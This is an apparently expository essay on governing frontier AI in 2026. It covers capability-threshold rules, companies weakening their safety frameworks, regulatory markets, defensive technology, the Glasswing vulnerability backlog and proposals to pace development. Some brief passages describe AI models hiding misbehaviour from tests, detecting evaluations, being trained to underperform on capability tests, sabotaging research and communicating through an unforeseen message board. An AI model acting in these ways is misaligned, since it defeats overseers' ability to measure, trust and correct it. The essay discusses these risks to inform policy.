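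Every organisation with inside knowledge is also a security risk, because it gives thieves another target. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later systematically probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

### Rules that take effect at a capability threshold

If legislators debate a response only after a danger appears, they have to settle the facts and the remedy at the same time. A threshold rule settles the remedy in advance by stating that if a model can do X, the developer must have safeguard Y in place. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls these if-then commitments and finds them central to many of the safety frameworks AI companies have written for themselves.

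Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties safeguards to what a model can do. One threshold is the ability to give people with only basic technical training significant help in making chemical or biological weapons. For a model that reaches it, Anthropic commits to filtering the model's answers, controlling who can bypass the filters, and strengthening protection against theft of the model.

Some evidence suggests that threshold rules speed up preparation. Developers have applied stronger safeguards without waiting for proof that a model had reached a threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists the pressure to get safeguards ready in time among the policy's past successes. This is the company's own assessment, but it is plausible because engineers who know which safeguard they will need can start building it before the model is ready.

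Thresholds are hardest to write for abilities that nobody can measure well. For automated AI research, Anthropic considers the threshold crossed if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly caused much of a doubling in the rate of progress. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (nine times nine) rather than an 18-fold one.

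Anthropic has to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI's help, which nobody can observe. Precise thresholds also become outdated, because a test that separates dangerous models from harmless ones this year may be easy for every model next year. Companies therefore have to revise their frameworks, which gives them an opportunity to weaken those frameworks.

### How companies revised their own thresholds

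On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the best-known commitment of this kind. Its earlier policy implied that it would pause development and release if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the change as replacing a binary trigger with more flexible responses. Anthropic also turned its own commitment to protect against theft by the best-resourced states into a recommendation for the whole industry. It removed the earlier of its two thresholds for automated AI research, the ability to do the work of an entry-level researcher.

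Anthropic's main reason was competition. If one developer stops and the others do not, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that stopped can no longer do safety research on the best models. Its second reason applies to threshold rules in general. If crossing a threshold triggers very expensive measures, the company doing the measuring has an incentive to find that it has not crossed the threshold.

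In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the revision but came to view it more favourably. They point out that the pause commitment was never as firm as it looked, because an escape clause let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. They prefer an honest statement to a promise the company would not keep. They also credit Anthropic with keeping its existing safeguards and adding a public risk report every three to six months. But they think the change makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks. In their view, an actual pause would have been a credible warning that might have prompted governments to act, and a report in which Anthropic admits high risk while justifying release will not have the same effect.

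Other developers loosened their commitments too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that in February 2025 xAI committed to letting outside experts test its safeguards. By August, xAI stated in its framework only that it "may" give such experts unredacted versions of what it publishes.

The broadest evidence comes from Zhu (2026). *Silent Revision* uses the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks to trace 710 commitments through twelve revisions, eleven of them made in 2025 or 2026. Developers weakened, removed or moved elsewhere 230 (75 per cent) of the 306 existing commitments that changed materially. Where developers gave some explanation for a revision, readers could not have identified 64 per cent of the material changes from it, and for 30 per cent the explanation did not even mention the type of commitment involved. For instance, Google DeepMind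 had set one threshold at a substantial acceleration of AI research, "e.g. 2x" the rate of 2020 to 2024. It replaced this with an acceleration from "historical rates" and announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

The 75 per cent figure leaves out 173 new commitments. If they count as changes, the share that weakened the frameworks falls to just under half. The count also gives a trivial commitment the same weight as a vital one. AI models did much of the coding, and nobody other than Zhu checked it independently, though two other models reached similar totals on a sample. Developers were probably replacing some promises with new ones, but it is fairly clear that existing promises weakened overall.

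Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. No legislature works at that speed, so company rules solve the problem of slow revision. But they fail as constraints because a company can rewrite a rule before complying becomes expensive. Anthropic itself thinks third parties with authority over all frontier developers would probably be the best judges of whether a safety case is adequate.

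### Broad laws with delegated detail

A legislature can avoid letting companies set the rules without writing every threshold into a statute. It can pass a broad duty, such as an obligation to prevent catastrophic misuse, and let an agency set and update the technical requirements. The agency must also be able to change the consequences attached to those requirements, or an update can produce an absurd result like the one Marchant found in American air-pollution law.

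The objection to delegation is that it moves important decisions from elected representatives to officials. Khan adds that a body free to revise its own standards is permanently open to influence from "the most technically capable party before it", here the AI companies. Under OpenAI's June proposal, CAISI would develop its measuring methods with the firms it measures. American agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and give reasons for the final version. This takes months, but it exposes private lobbying to public argument and lets companies plan.

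Legislatures can also keep a veto without approving every change. British ministers make many rules that stand unless either House of Parliament annuls them within about 40 days. Parliament very rarely does so, which keeps the procedure fast but makes democratic control fairly weak. That control would be stronger if independent experts advised members on which changes deserved a vote.

OpenAI wants federal rules to replace the state laws. Khan warns that if Congress overrides the state laws before CAISI has working tests and definitions, the country will have neither set of rules for a while. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping each state law in force until its federal replacement is operating.

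Scheduled reviews guard against forgetting to update rules. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to reassess their frameworks at least every twelve months. Anthropic's risk reports are due every three to six months. At METR's rate, the time horizon grows 1.6-fold in three months, 2.7-fold in six and about sevenfold in twelve. A yearly review is therefore slow for frontier AI, and a law could bring the review forward if a model passes a certain level.

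Reviews also need a record of what changed. California requires a developer that materially modifies its framework to publish the new text and a justification within thirty days, and the European code requires a log of how and why the framework changed. Because explanations of this kind had missed most of the changes, Zhu proposes that developers list every altered commitment and the direction of each change. Such a list takes little time to write and doesn't delay the release of a model.

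### Licensed private regulators

A rule has no effect until someone applies it to particular models. In 2019, Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed that governments create a market for this work. In a regulatory market, the government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum acceptable risk of some harm, and licenses private regulators to achieve it. Every AI developer must buy the services of one of these regulators, which write the detailed rules, design the tests and carry out the inspections. The regulators compete on cost and quality, and the government checks their results and withdraws the licences of those that fail.

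Private regulators could shorten the last two stages considerably, because they can change a test in a week and pay salaries that attract AI researchers. The main objection is capture, since developers will prefer a lenient regulator and regulators need clients. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed.

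Suppose that leniency earns a private regulator an extra *g* in fees, that the government discovers it with probability *p*, and that losing the licence costs *R*. Leniency loses money on average only if

pR > g.

If *g* is $10 million and *R* is $200 million, the government has to catch more than 5 per cent of lenient regulators. That seems achievable for common harms such as fraud, where officials can compare the results of different regulators' clients. It is much harder for rare catastrophes, because strict and lenient regulators will have the same clean record until a disaster happens.

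Frontier AI is also a very small market, with roughly five developers in the United States by Khan's count. Khan argues that with so few, the government might assess them itself faster and more independently than a private industry built from nothing could. Losing even one client could cost a private regulator a fifth or more of its income, which makes *g* large. Regulatory markets look better suited to the thousands of firms that build products on frontier models than to the few that train them.

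### Automated checks and AI tools for regulators

Software can apply some rules in hours. In *The Moral Check*, Amin, Zinaida and Ali (2026) propose automated gates that block a release if a model fails any critical safety test, however well it does on the others. The gates would block a model that failed a test on biological weapons, even if it averaged 90 per cent across ten tests. After release, the software would keep monitoring the model and could return users to an earlier version.

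Banifatemi and Yee Amezaga want continuous monitoring of this kind to replace periodic audits. They write that organisations with systematic monitoring have fewer deployment delays, which would mean that this safeguard also saves time. But their article gives no figures for this, and Banifatemi works for Cognizant, which supplies one of the monitoring products the article recommends.

Automated checks find only the problems that people designed them to find. Amin and colleagues themselves report that safeguards which hold for a single question often weaken over a long conversation, and that automated evaluators can share the same mistakes and reinforce each other's unjustified confidence. A regulator that relied only on automated checks would have missed the message board that OpenAI's models were using, because nobody had imagined one. Automation is more useful if it handles routine checks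 so that inspectors can look for unexpected problems.

AI can also help regulators read company frameworks. In the study of these frameworks, Zhu used Anthropic's Claude to make a first comparison of all 710 commitments. Repeated runs gave similar results on which changes were material, but less consistent results on whether the company had disclosed them. Zhu reread the disputed cases and changed 125 of the earlier judgments on disclosure. The EU's AI Office receives each framework update within five business days, so it could use AI to compare each new version with the old one almost immediately. It would be wise to use models from more than one developer, because an official who uses Claude to check Anthropic depends on the company being inspected.

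### One dangerous capability handled in three ways

Suppose AI agents become able to break into hospital networks without human help. The table shows how many months three responses might plausibly take. The numbers are illustrative, except for two under ordinary legislation: the 9 months to decide and the 13 months to take effect are from New York's RAISE Act.

| Stage | Ordinary legislation | Agency with delegated powers | Threshold rule already in force |
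|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Gathering evidence | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Deciding | 9 | 8 | 0.5 |
| Taking effect | 13 | 3 | 1 |
| First enforcement | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Total months | 34 | 23 | 6 |
| Growth of the time horizon meanwhile | 260-fold | 43-fold | 2.7-fold |

Under ordinary legislation, officials learn of the problem when hospitals report break-ins, and experts then spend half a year establishing that AI agents are responsible. Legislators draft and pass a bill, companies get time to prepare, and inspectors begin work. An agency with delegated powers starts from the same reports but writes a rule itself after public consultation. Under a threshold rule, the law already requires developers to test new models for the ability to carry out such break-ins before using them internally. If a test finds it, embedded evaluators confirm the result, a regulator declares the threshold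 crossed, and the developer has a month to switch on safeguards it has already prepared.

The threshold rule saves 28 months compared with ordinary legislation, and 20.5 of those months come from deciding faster and having the decision take effect sooner. If a government adopted the better tests and the embedded evaluators but still had to pass a new law each time, its response would take 28 months instead of 34. Better information therefore helps most when a government already has the power to act on it.

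The fast column also depends on earlier work. At New York's pace, a threshold law takes effect 22 months after it is proposed, so it does nothing about a danger that appears in the meantime. It must also name the right ability. If it covers bank networks but not hospitals, officials have to act through the agency, which takes 23 months, or 34 if the legislature gave the agency no general powers. A legislature that passes a threshold law should therefore also delegate some authority to address dangers the thresholds miss.

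The one month allowed for taking effect is the least reliable number in the table, because it holds only if a working safeguard already exists. If engineers need a year to invent one after the regulator declares the threshold crossed, the total rises from 6 months to 17, and the time horizon grows 16-fold while hospitals wait for the safeguard.

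## Developing protective technology first

A threshold rule can take effect within a month only if a working safeguard already exists, so someone has to build the safeguard before the danger appears. The general strategy, called differential technological development, is to change the order in which technologies arrive so that defences come before the dangers they address.

### From Bostrom to defensive acceleration

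*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) argues that nobody can fully enforce a ban on a profitable technology in a world with many independent powers and limited surveillance. That matters little for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, because partial compliance still helps, but a single breach could be fatal if the technology is a tiny machine that copies itself in the wild. People have some influence over how fast different technologies develop, and perhaps over their order. Bostrom therefore proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others. Defences should be in place before offensive abilities spread to many countries, because it is extremely hard to stop a widely shared secret from spreading further.

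Bostrom judged a technology by its effect on total danger, so his list of technologies to promote included surveillance and even superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

Twenty years later, in *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) recast the idea for people who fund and regulate research, and gave "defensive" a narrower meaning. Sandberg, a co-author, explains the categories in a later chapter (in *Differential Technology Development*). A safety technology modifies the risky technology itself, as carbon capture does for a coal plant. A defensive technology reduces the harm without changing its source. A substitute, such as solar power, provides the same benefit with less risk. In AI, alignment methods are safety technologies, while repairing software that a model might attack is defensive. In their summary, *differential technology development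 preprint on the concept*, Sandbrink and colleagues also see merit in counting methods and the design of institutions as technology, which would make a threshold rule a protective technology too.

*My techno-optimism* (2023), by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, added a political condition. It calls for "d/acc", or defensive acceleration, where the "d" also stands for decentralised, democratic and differential. Buterin considers a technology defensive if it helps people protect themselves against others, preferably without relying on a powerful central authority. Vaccines, air filters and tools for spotting scams qualify. Mass surveillance might prevent attacks, and it passed Bostrom's test, but it fails Buterin's because it concentrates power.

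### Keeping the speed and changing the mix

In differential development, capability and protection are separate variables. Suppose danger is proportional to offensive ability divided by defensive ability. If offence doubles every six months and defence every twelve, danger doubles every year. A society could hold danger constant by slowing offence to one doubling a year, or by speeding defence up to one doubling every six months and leaving capability growth alone. Faster defence still uses researchers and computing power that might have gone into capabilities, so it would probably slow capability growth somewhat.

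The strategy also appeals to people who disagree about whether delay makes the world safer. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, guessed that a superintelligence built immediately would carry a 50 per cent risk of existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would reduce that risk by about one percentage point. On those numbers, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it adds less than one point of risk from other sources, such as engineered pandemics. Doubling the pace of alignment research removes an extra point a year without the risk that delay adds. The numbers are very rough, but the argument also holds for other values.

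Protection also needs less agreement than restraint does. Suppose ten developers could each build a dangerous technology, and each has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. Now suppose ten funders could each pay for a defence, and each has a 20 per cent chance of seeing its value. If they also decide independently, the chance that at least one pays is about 89 per cent. Sandberg makes this point without numbers, and thinks it favours funding defences over trying to stop dangerous inventions.

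Even so, Buterin came to accept that building defences faster might not be enough. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) wrote that the most compelling criticism was that strong AI may be only a few years away, which would leave too little time to build the defences, so people would also have to slow the dangerous work. Buterin's answer was to make people legally liable for harm done with AI and, if that proved too weak, to have the means of cutting the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Bostrom's definition of differential development had included slowing dangerous technologies from the start. Differential development is therefore compatible with pacing, and may depend on it if time is short.

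Developing protective technology first works only if people can tell which technologies are protective and can speed those up separately. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that both are sometimes possible. The protection must also reach the people who need it before the danger does.

### Telling defence from offence

In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) doubts that people can reliably identify defensive work. A missile shield looks defensive, but many analysts of Ronald Reagan's "Star Wars" programme argued that a country safe from retaliation would be more likely to strike first. Some well-informed people have told Nielsen that brain-computer interfaces are obviously defensive because they might help humans keep up with AI. Others find them obviously offensive, and a government or company could use them to influence people. Opinions also change. Nielsen suspects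 few people today would agree with Bostrom's 2002 view that work on superintelligence is protective.

Experts can miss an offensive use. In the 1960s, Soviet censors saw no military value in the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on surfaces that do not reflect radar, so they let him publish it, and American engineers used it to develop a stealth bomber. Sandberg, who tells this story, thinks foresight is easier if the danger follows from a defining feature of the technology, or if the technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly. Nielsen accepts that the effect of existing technologies is often reasonably clear, as with flame-retardant building materials. His objection is therefore much stronger against a bet on the distant future than against repairing known software flaws.

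Dual use is a more immediate difficulty for AI. Chan and colleagues note that a system that identifies software flaws can help both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them. They think the key question is whether defenders can use such a system before harmful uses spread.

### Speeding up defence on its own

Governments have sped up the development of technologies before. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme probably each brought their technology forward by a decade or more, but Sandberg calls them bad examples because they took a noticeable share of a superpower's budget during an arms race. Solar power is a better example. The price of a solar module has fallen by about 20 per cent with each doubling of total shipments, so ten doublings cut it by almost 90 per cent. But this took decades of steady support, and AI developers may not have that much time.

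Encryption is a favourable case for this strategy because cryptographers know what the danger is and can address it directly. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break nearly all the encryption now in use, and cryptographers are trying to get replacements in place before anyone builds one.

Protective technology for AI may arrive late unless someone makes a special effort to develop it. McAleese points out that a developer can build a harmful superintelligence just by figuring out how to make it work, while building a safe one also requires solving alignment. Less careful developers therefore have less work to do in a race.

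Even a finished safeguard may go unused. In the 1960s American engineers began fitting nuclear weapons with electronic locks that required a code. Sandberg writes that the armed forces resented the locks and took many years to introduce them fully, and that they may have set some of the codes to all zeros.

### Software flaws in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives companies and open-source projects access to its Mythos model to find flaws in critical software. Anthropic also reports some flaws to open-source projects itself and keeps a public ledger of them. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that in November the security firm VulnCheck reviewed seven months of results and counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. Maintainers are the people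 who look after a piece of software, often as volunteers.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) gives the figures for each stage on 2 November. The last two rows come from the ledger and the others from Anthropic's dashboard, so the percentages are approximate.

| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by AI | 37,966 | |
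| Reviewed by outsiders | 6,376 | 17% |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 | 94% |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 85% |
| Marked as fixed | 217 | 4% |

Most of the delay occurs at two stages that depend on human work. Reviewers examined 1,368 possible flaws between 26 August and 2 November, or about 20 a day. At that rate, they would need more than four years to examine the 31,590 still waiting. The backlog is also growing. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 26,153 findings in early September, so AI added almost 12,000 in about two months, roughly ten times as many as people reviewed. The number of flaws marked as fixed rose by only 15 over the same two months.

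More reports can slow repairs, because maintainers have to read mistaken reports before rejecting them. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) lists 1,654 duplicates, almost eight times the number of fixes. It also objects that Anthropic's scanner for open-source software leaves maintainers to check the results. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of the scanner's 34 published reports.

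The ledger probably makes repair look slower than it is. Garrity notes that Anthropic published it on 22 May and did not update it until about the start of September, so it doesn't reliably show when repairs took place. On 30 November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reported 629 confirmed patches for the same 5,087 flaws, which is still only 12 per cent. Because the total had not changed, the higher figure may reflect a different way of counting more than a burst of repairs in November.

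The ledger also omits the companies best able to repair their own software. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can find and patch flaws without adding anything to the ledger. Anthropic's 18,000 internal fixes suggest that repair can be quick when the organisation that finds a flaw also owns the software and pays the engineers, but without a count of the issues found, the fix rate is unknown.

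Commercial software can have a backlog of unfixed flaws too. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) describes flaws that the firm Alt Security found in software that connects AI assistants to other computer systems. Suppliers had released fixes for the five flaws the firm had made public, but many of the dozens it had reported privately were still unfixed. Publicity may have led the suppliers to fix those five sooner, or the firm may have made them public because fixes were ready.

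More known flaws do not necessarily mean more attacks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers exploit 2 per cent of the 50,000 flaws found each year, or 1,000, and that AI doubles the number found to 100,000. If attackers still exploit 2 per cent, they exploit 2,000 flaws. If they cannot use any of the extra flaws, they still exploit 1,000, and the share falls to 1 per cent.

Attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws that VulnCheck credits Anthropic with finding, or about 0.5 per cent. Defenders may have reached these flaws first, which is what differential development is meant to achieve. VulnCheck offers another explanation, that many of the findings were not very important.

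This defence is put to use in time in some places but not in others, and the difference depends more on who repairs the flaws than on how good the AI is. If finding a flaw takes a day and repairing it takes 90 days, a model that finds it in an hour shortens the whole process by about 1 per cent. Paying maintainers, or sending them a tested patch with each report, would help much more and would not slow AI development.

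Anthropic has so far concentrated on access and deadlines. In October it opened its flaw-finding models to more defenders, in three tiers. *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, by Todd, quotes experts who still considered repair the bottleneck. From January 2027 Anthropic plans a 30-day disclosure period for serious flaws. If it publishes the details after 30 days whether or not a patch exists, careless suppliers will have a reason to hurry, but an overworked volunteer may not finish a patch before the flaw is public. Buterin's idea of making owners liable for equipment that an AI hijacks would put the pressure on people with more money. A hospital group or bank that might have to pay for the damage would have good reason to fund the maintainers of the software it runs.

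Until the backlog shrinks, who gets flaw-finding models first matters a great deal. If defenders need six months to repair the flaws a model finds, and attackers get an equally good model after three, attackers could have up to three months to exploit flaws that remain unrepaired. Defenders could close that gap by repairing flaws faster, or developers could do so by keeping such models from the public for longer.

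### Whether AI speeds up safety research equally

Chan and colleagues think safety research may be harder to accelerate than capability research because safety is harder to measure. If so, safety could fall further behind as AI speeds up research. A capability researcher can try a hundred changes and keep the ones that raise a test score. A safety researcher who does the same may be misled, because a model that has learned to hide its misbehaviour gets the same score as one that has stopped misbehaving.

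An invented example shows how much more AI could speed up capability work than safety work. Suppose AI does some research tasks ten times as fast as people and doesn't help with the rest. If those tasks make up 90 per cent of capability work, that work goes 1/(0.1 + 0.09), or about 5.3, times as fast. If they make up half of safety work, that work goes 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8, times as fast. To keep the old balance between the two, a company would need almost three times as many people on safety, assuming that output grows in line with staff. If it hired no one, the same amount of safety research would have to provide almost three times as much protection.

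Human review has fallen far behind in software security, even though results there are easier to check than in alignment. An engineer can prove that a flaw exists by breaking into a test system, and can check that the same attack fails after a repair. Alignment researchers have no equally decisive test, so they will probably need more human judgement for each result.

Some safety work should benefit a lot, though. Chan and colleagues point out that AI agents leave detailed logs and that companies can monitor them continuously, which would be impractical and unacceptable with human staff. AI can also build tools for reading those logs. If AI takes over routine coding, researchers will have more time for oversight, unless their employer uses that time to advance capabilities faster.

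When they wrote in March 2026, there was little evidence on whether AI helped safety teams as much as other teams. Existing tests mostly covered software engineering, so they propose new ones for safety tasks such as working out what happens inside a model or attacking it to find weaknesses. Companies could then compare AI's progress on those tasks with its progress on capability research. They could also run experiments in which people do both kinds of work with and without AI, or ask safety staff and the teams that train new models how much time AI saves them. A survey is the cheapest option but the least reliable. A company that found AI was helping capability research much more than safety could move staff and computing power to safety before its next model widened the gap.

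## Proposals to slow or cap frontier development

If safety research falls behind even when companies give it more staff and computing power, the other way to narrow the gap is to slow capability research. People have proposed this since at least 2023, but their demands and reasons have changed.

### From a six-month pause to an option to slow down

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. No major laboratory paused, and Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, started a new AI company, xAI, the same year.

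The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026 asked for much less, although they were much closer to the work. Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist all signed. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party to support them, but did not want a pause.

Some supporters of pacing would accept faster progress than today's. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who signed the letter, envisions a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate", according to *The Pacing of the Frontier*. The Washington think tank IFP also thinks paced AI research might improve capabilities much faster than now. It wants companies to move staff and computing power out of automated AI research only if that research crosses a risk threshold. The AI Futures Project, a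 research group that writes detailed scenarios of AI development, wants far more delay. The group's July plan for an international agreement would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

Amodei was late to support pacing frontier development. In January, Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, complained that some of the least sensible voices had dominated the debate in 2023 and 2024 and had called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. In September he stood by his objection to a pause in 2023, but thought that researchers could now use the time that slowing down would give them. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or deceive people significantly, so Amodei compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.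 Today's models do misbehave in ways that researchers can study. He believes that an extra year or two of alignment work, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk.

This is a good argument about alignment research but a weaker one about institutions. The 2023 letter proposed that laboratories use the time to agree on shared safety protocols and that policymakers use it to build up oversight. Legislators could have started without better models. But at the pace of New York's RAISE Act, a law proposed in March 2023 would have taken effect in January 2025, so six months would have covered only a small part of the process. Legislators would also have had to guess which dangers the law should address.

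### Input limits, safety gates and speed limits

In *Threading the Needle* (March 2026), Leicht called pausing AI "bad policy and worse politics". A government could instead slow development without pausing it, using input limits, safety gates or speed limits. Each controls development at a different point, so what a regulator has to observe depends on the measure.

An input limit restricts the resources used in development, such as chips or the share of computing power a company may use for research. Chips are easy to count and large data centres are hard to hide, but companies can keep getting more out of the chips they have. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, freezing computing power would cut growth only from ninefold to threefold, and AI that speeds up work on algorithms would restore some of the lost growth.

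A safety gate forbids the next step of development or release until the developer meets a safety standard. The threshold rules in company frameworks are gates. The regulator has to see the test results and judge whether the safeguards work. A gate doesn't set a speed, so a company that solves its safety problems quickly can move quickly, which gives it a reason to work on them. The company can cheat by tuning its safeguards to the test, and a model that detects the test can behave differently and make the results misleading. If nobody knows how to meet the standard, the gate becomes a halt of unknown length.

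A speed limit would cap how much capability may grow in a given period. For example, it might allow the time horizon to double each year, whereas at METR's current rate it grows about sevenfold. The regulator must measure capability directly, including that of unreleased models. A company could respond by training models to do badly on the tests, or by splitting its best abilities among several specialised models that each stay under the limit. A fixed limit also holds back safe progress. The adaptive limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo studied would rise after good news, which requires someone to decide what counts as good news.

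Release dates are much easier to observe than capability. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* therefore proposes spacing out frontier releases by calendar time, with some thresholds to determine which releases count. This would slow the spread of new abilities to the public but do little about recursive self-improvement, because companies use new models internally before releasing them. As *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* argues, a limit has to apply to the part of the technology where the risk arises.

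### Four options from the AI Futures Project

A week after the employees' letter, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published *How to pace the US frontier*, which gives the American government four options for pacing AI development. They spent less than a week on the options and called them tentative. They think the government could impose pacing almost immediately, although preparation would make it cheaper and more effective. Under their proposal, the government would start with the simplest option and move towards better ones that are harder to run.

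The simplest proposal is a pause on improving frontier models, including models that companies use only internally. The government could enforce it by making companies use all their computing power for inference, which means running finished models for customers. Inspectors would have to confirm that none of it was used to train or improve a model. Companies could comply and still collect chips and new ideas, then train a much stronger model as soon as the pause ended.

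This pause has another drawback. It stops transition risk, because nobody trains a new model, but state risk keeps accruing because the existing models remain in use. All computing power serves customers, so the companies have none left for safety research. Unless outside researchers or governments make good use of the time, the pause adds danger without removing any. Lifland and colleagues regard it as a stopgap. Gan also considers a version in which the computing power freed from capability research goes to safety research.

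Compute floors require a company to devote minimum shares of its computing power to uses other than capability research. In the proposal's example, at least 70 per cent must go to serving outside customers and at least 25 per cent to safety research, which leaves at most 5 per cent for capability research. (Larsen and Dean, two of the co-authors, elsewhere favour a cap of 15 per cent.) In Gan's scenario, an unregulated laboratory devotes half its computing power to capability research, so the floors would cut that amount to a tenth. If quadrupling the computing power doubles the speed of research, research would slow to about a third of its former pace.

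The effect would not last, because computing power doubles every six months in the same scenario. After about 20 months, 5 per cent of the new total would equal half of the old one. Lifland and colleagues want the government to measure capabilities, for example with Epoch's index, and adjust the floors as it learns how well they work.

An obvious way for companies to cheat is to label capability research as safety research. Auditors would find the two hard to tell apart, so Lifland and colleagues would require companies to publish all the code and results from their safety computing, with limited exceptions. A company that hid capability research there would then have to share it with its rivals. However, some safety work, such as a method for catching misbehaving models, may be less useful once everyone can read it. The floor for customers also has a loophole. A company could sell cheap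 computing power to a friendly start-up that does research and shares the results, so auditors would need to know who the customers are.

The third option is an age limit on the models that companies use for AI research. Lifland and colleagues suggest allowing only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The limit would slow self-improvement and delay the point when AI systems can sabotage research or train their successors to share their aims. A regulator would have to know when each model finished training and which model each research team uses. A company might evade the rule by training an old model on a new one's answers to give it the new model's abilities. Lifland and colleagues recommend using either the age limit or compute floors, but not both.

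Their ideal is a cap on risk itself, for example less than 1 per cent existential risk per company per month, as judged by independent assessors. Companies could then choose the cheapest way to comply. They might agree to use safer algorithms that were ten times less efficient, which would be a poor choice for any of them under a rule that limited only computing power.

But the assessors would have to estimate a probability that nobody can observe. Honest experts could easily differ by a factor of ten, and companies would look for lenient assessors. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that such subjective judgments make the cap more vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government. A cap of one per cent a month also allows a lot of risk. If five companies stayed exactly at the cap for a year and their risks were independent, the chance of catastrophe would be about 45 per cent.

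### Amodei's draft law and Anthropic's fourteen days

Amodei's September plan had three steps. Companies would admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic has since done. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* describes Amodei's proposed deal with China, which would ban certain dangerous uses of AI, require safety tests before release and limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. He would combine the deal with export controls on chips.

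On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law with five elements in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and repeated that a pause was neither feasible nor desirable. Parekh (2026) summarises the elements in *AI*. Developers would have to assess the risks whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use, and again before release. The government or licensed third parties would test models and could block both releases and internal training. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory. Developers would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to help improve the next one. Models that reached set capability thresholds could not be trained or deployed unless their safety and security had improved to match.

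The power to block internal training is an important addition to Anthropic's June proposal, which dealt with releases. The law would include gates and a kind of speed limit, but would not restrict how much computing power an American company may use. Amodei also wants states to be free to go further in most areas and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees on both points, but considers even Anthropic's best practice "woefully inadequate".

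Amodei recommends a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which works like the AI Futures Project's age limit but is much shorter. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself. Anthropic may lengthen this later, and it can use the new model for safety and security work during the wait.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, writes that the inadequacy of a 14-day wait leaves him nearly speechless. He assumes that self-improvement would still need six generations of Claude to reach the level that worries him, which he considers optimistic. The table applies his six generations to each proposed wait, using METR's doubling time of 129 days.

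| Wait after training | Growth of the time horizon during one wait | Largest possible delay over six generations |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic's trial) | 8% | 12 weeks |
| 60 days | 38% | 12 months |
| 90 days | 62% | 18 months |
| 9 months (AI Futures Project) | 4.4-fold | 4.5 years |

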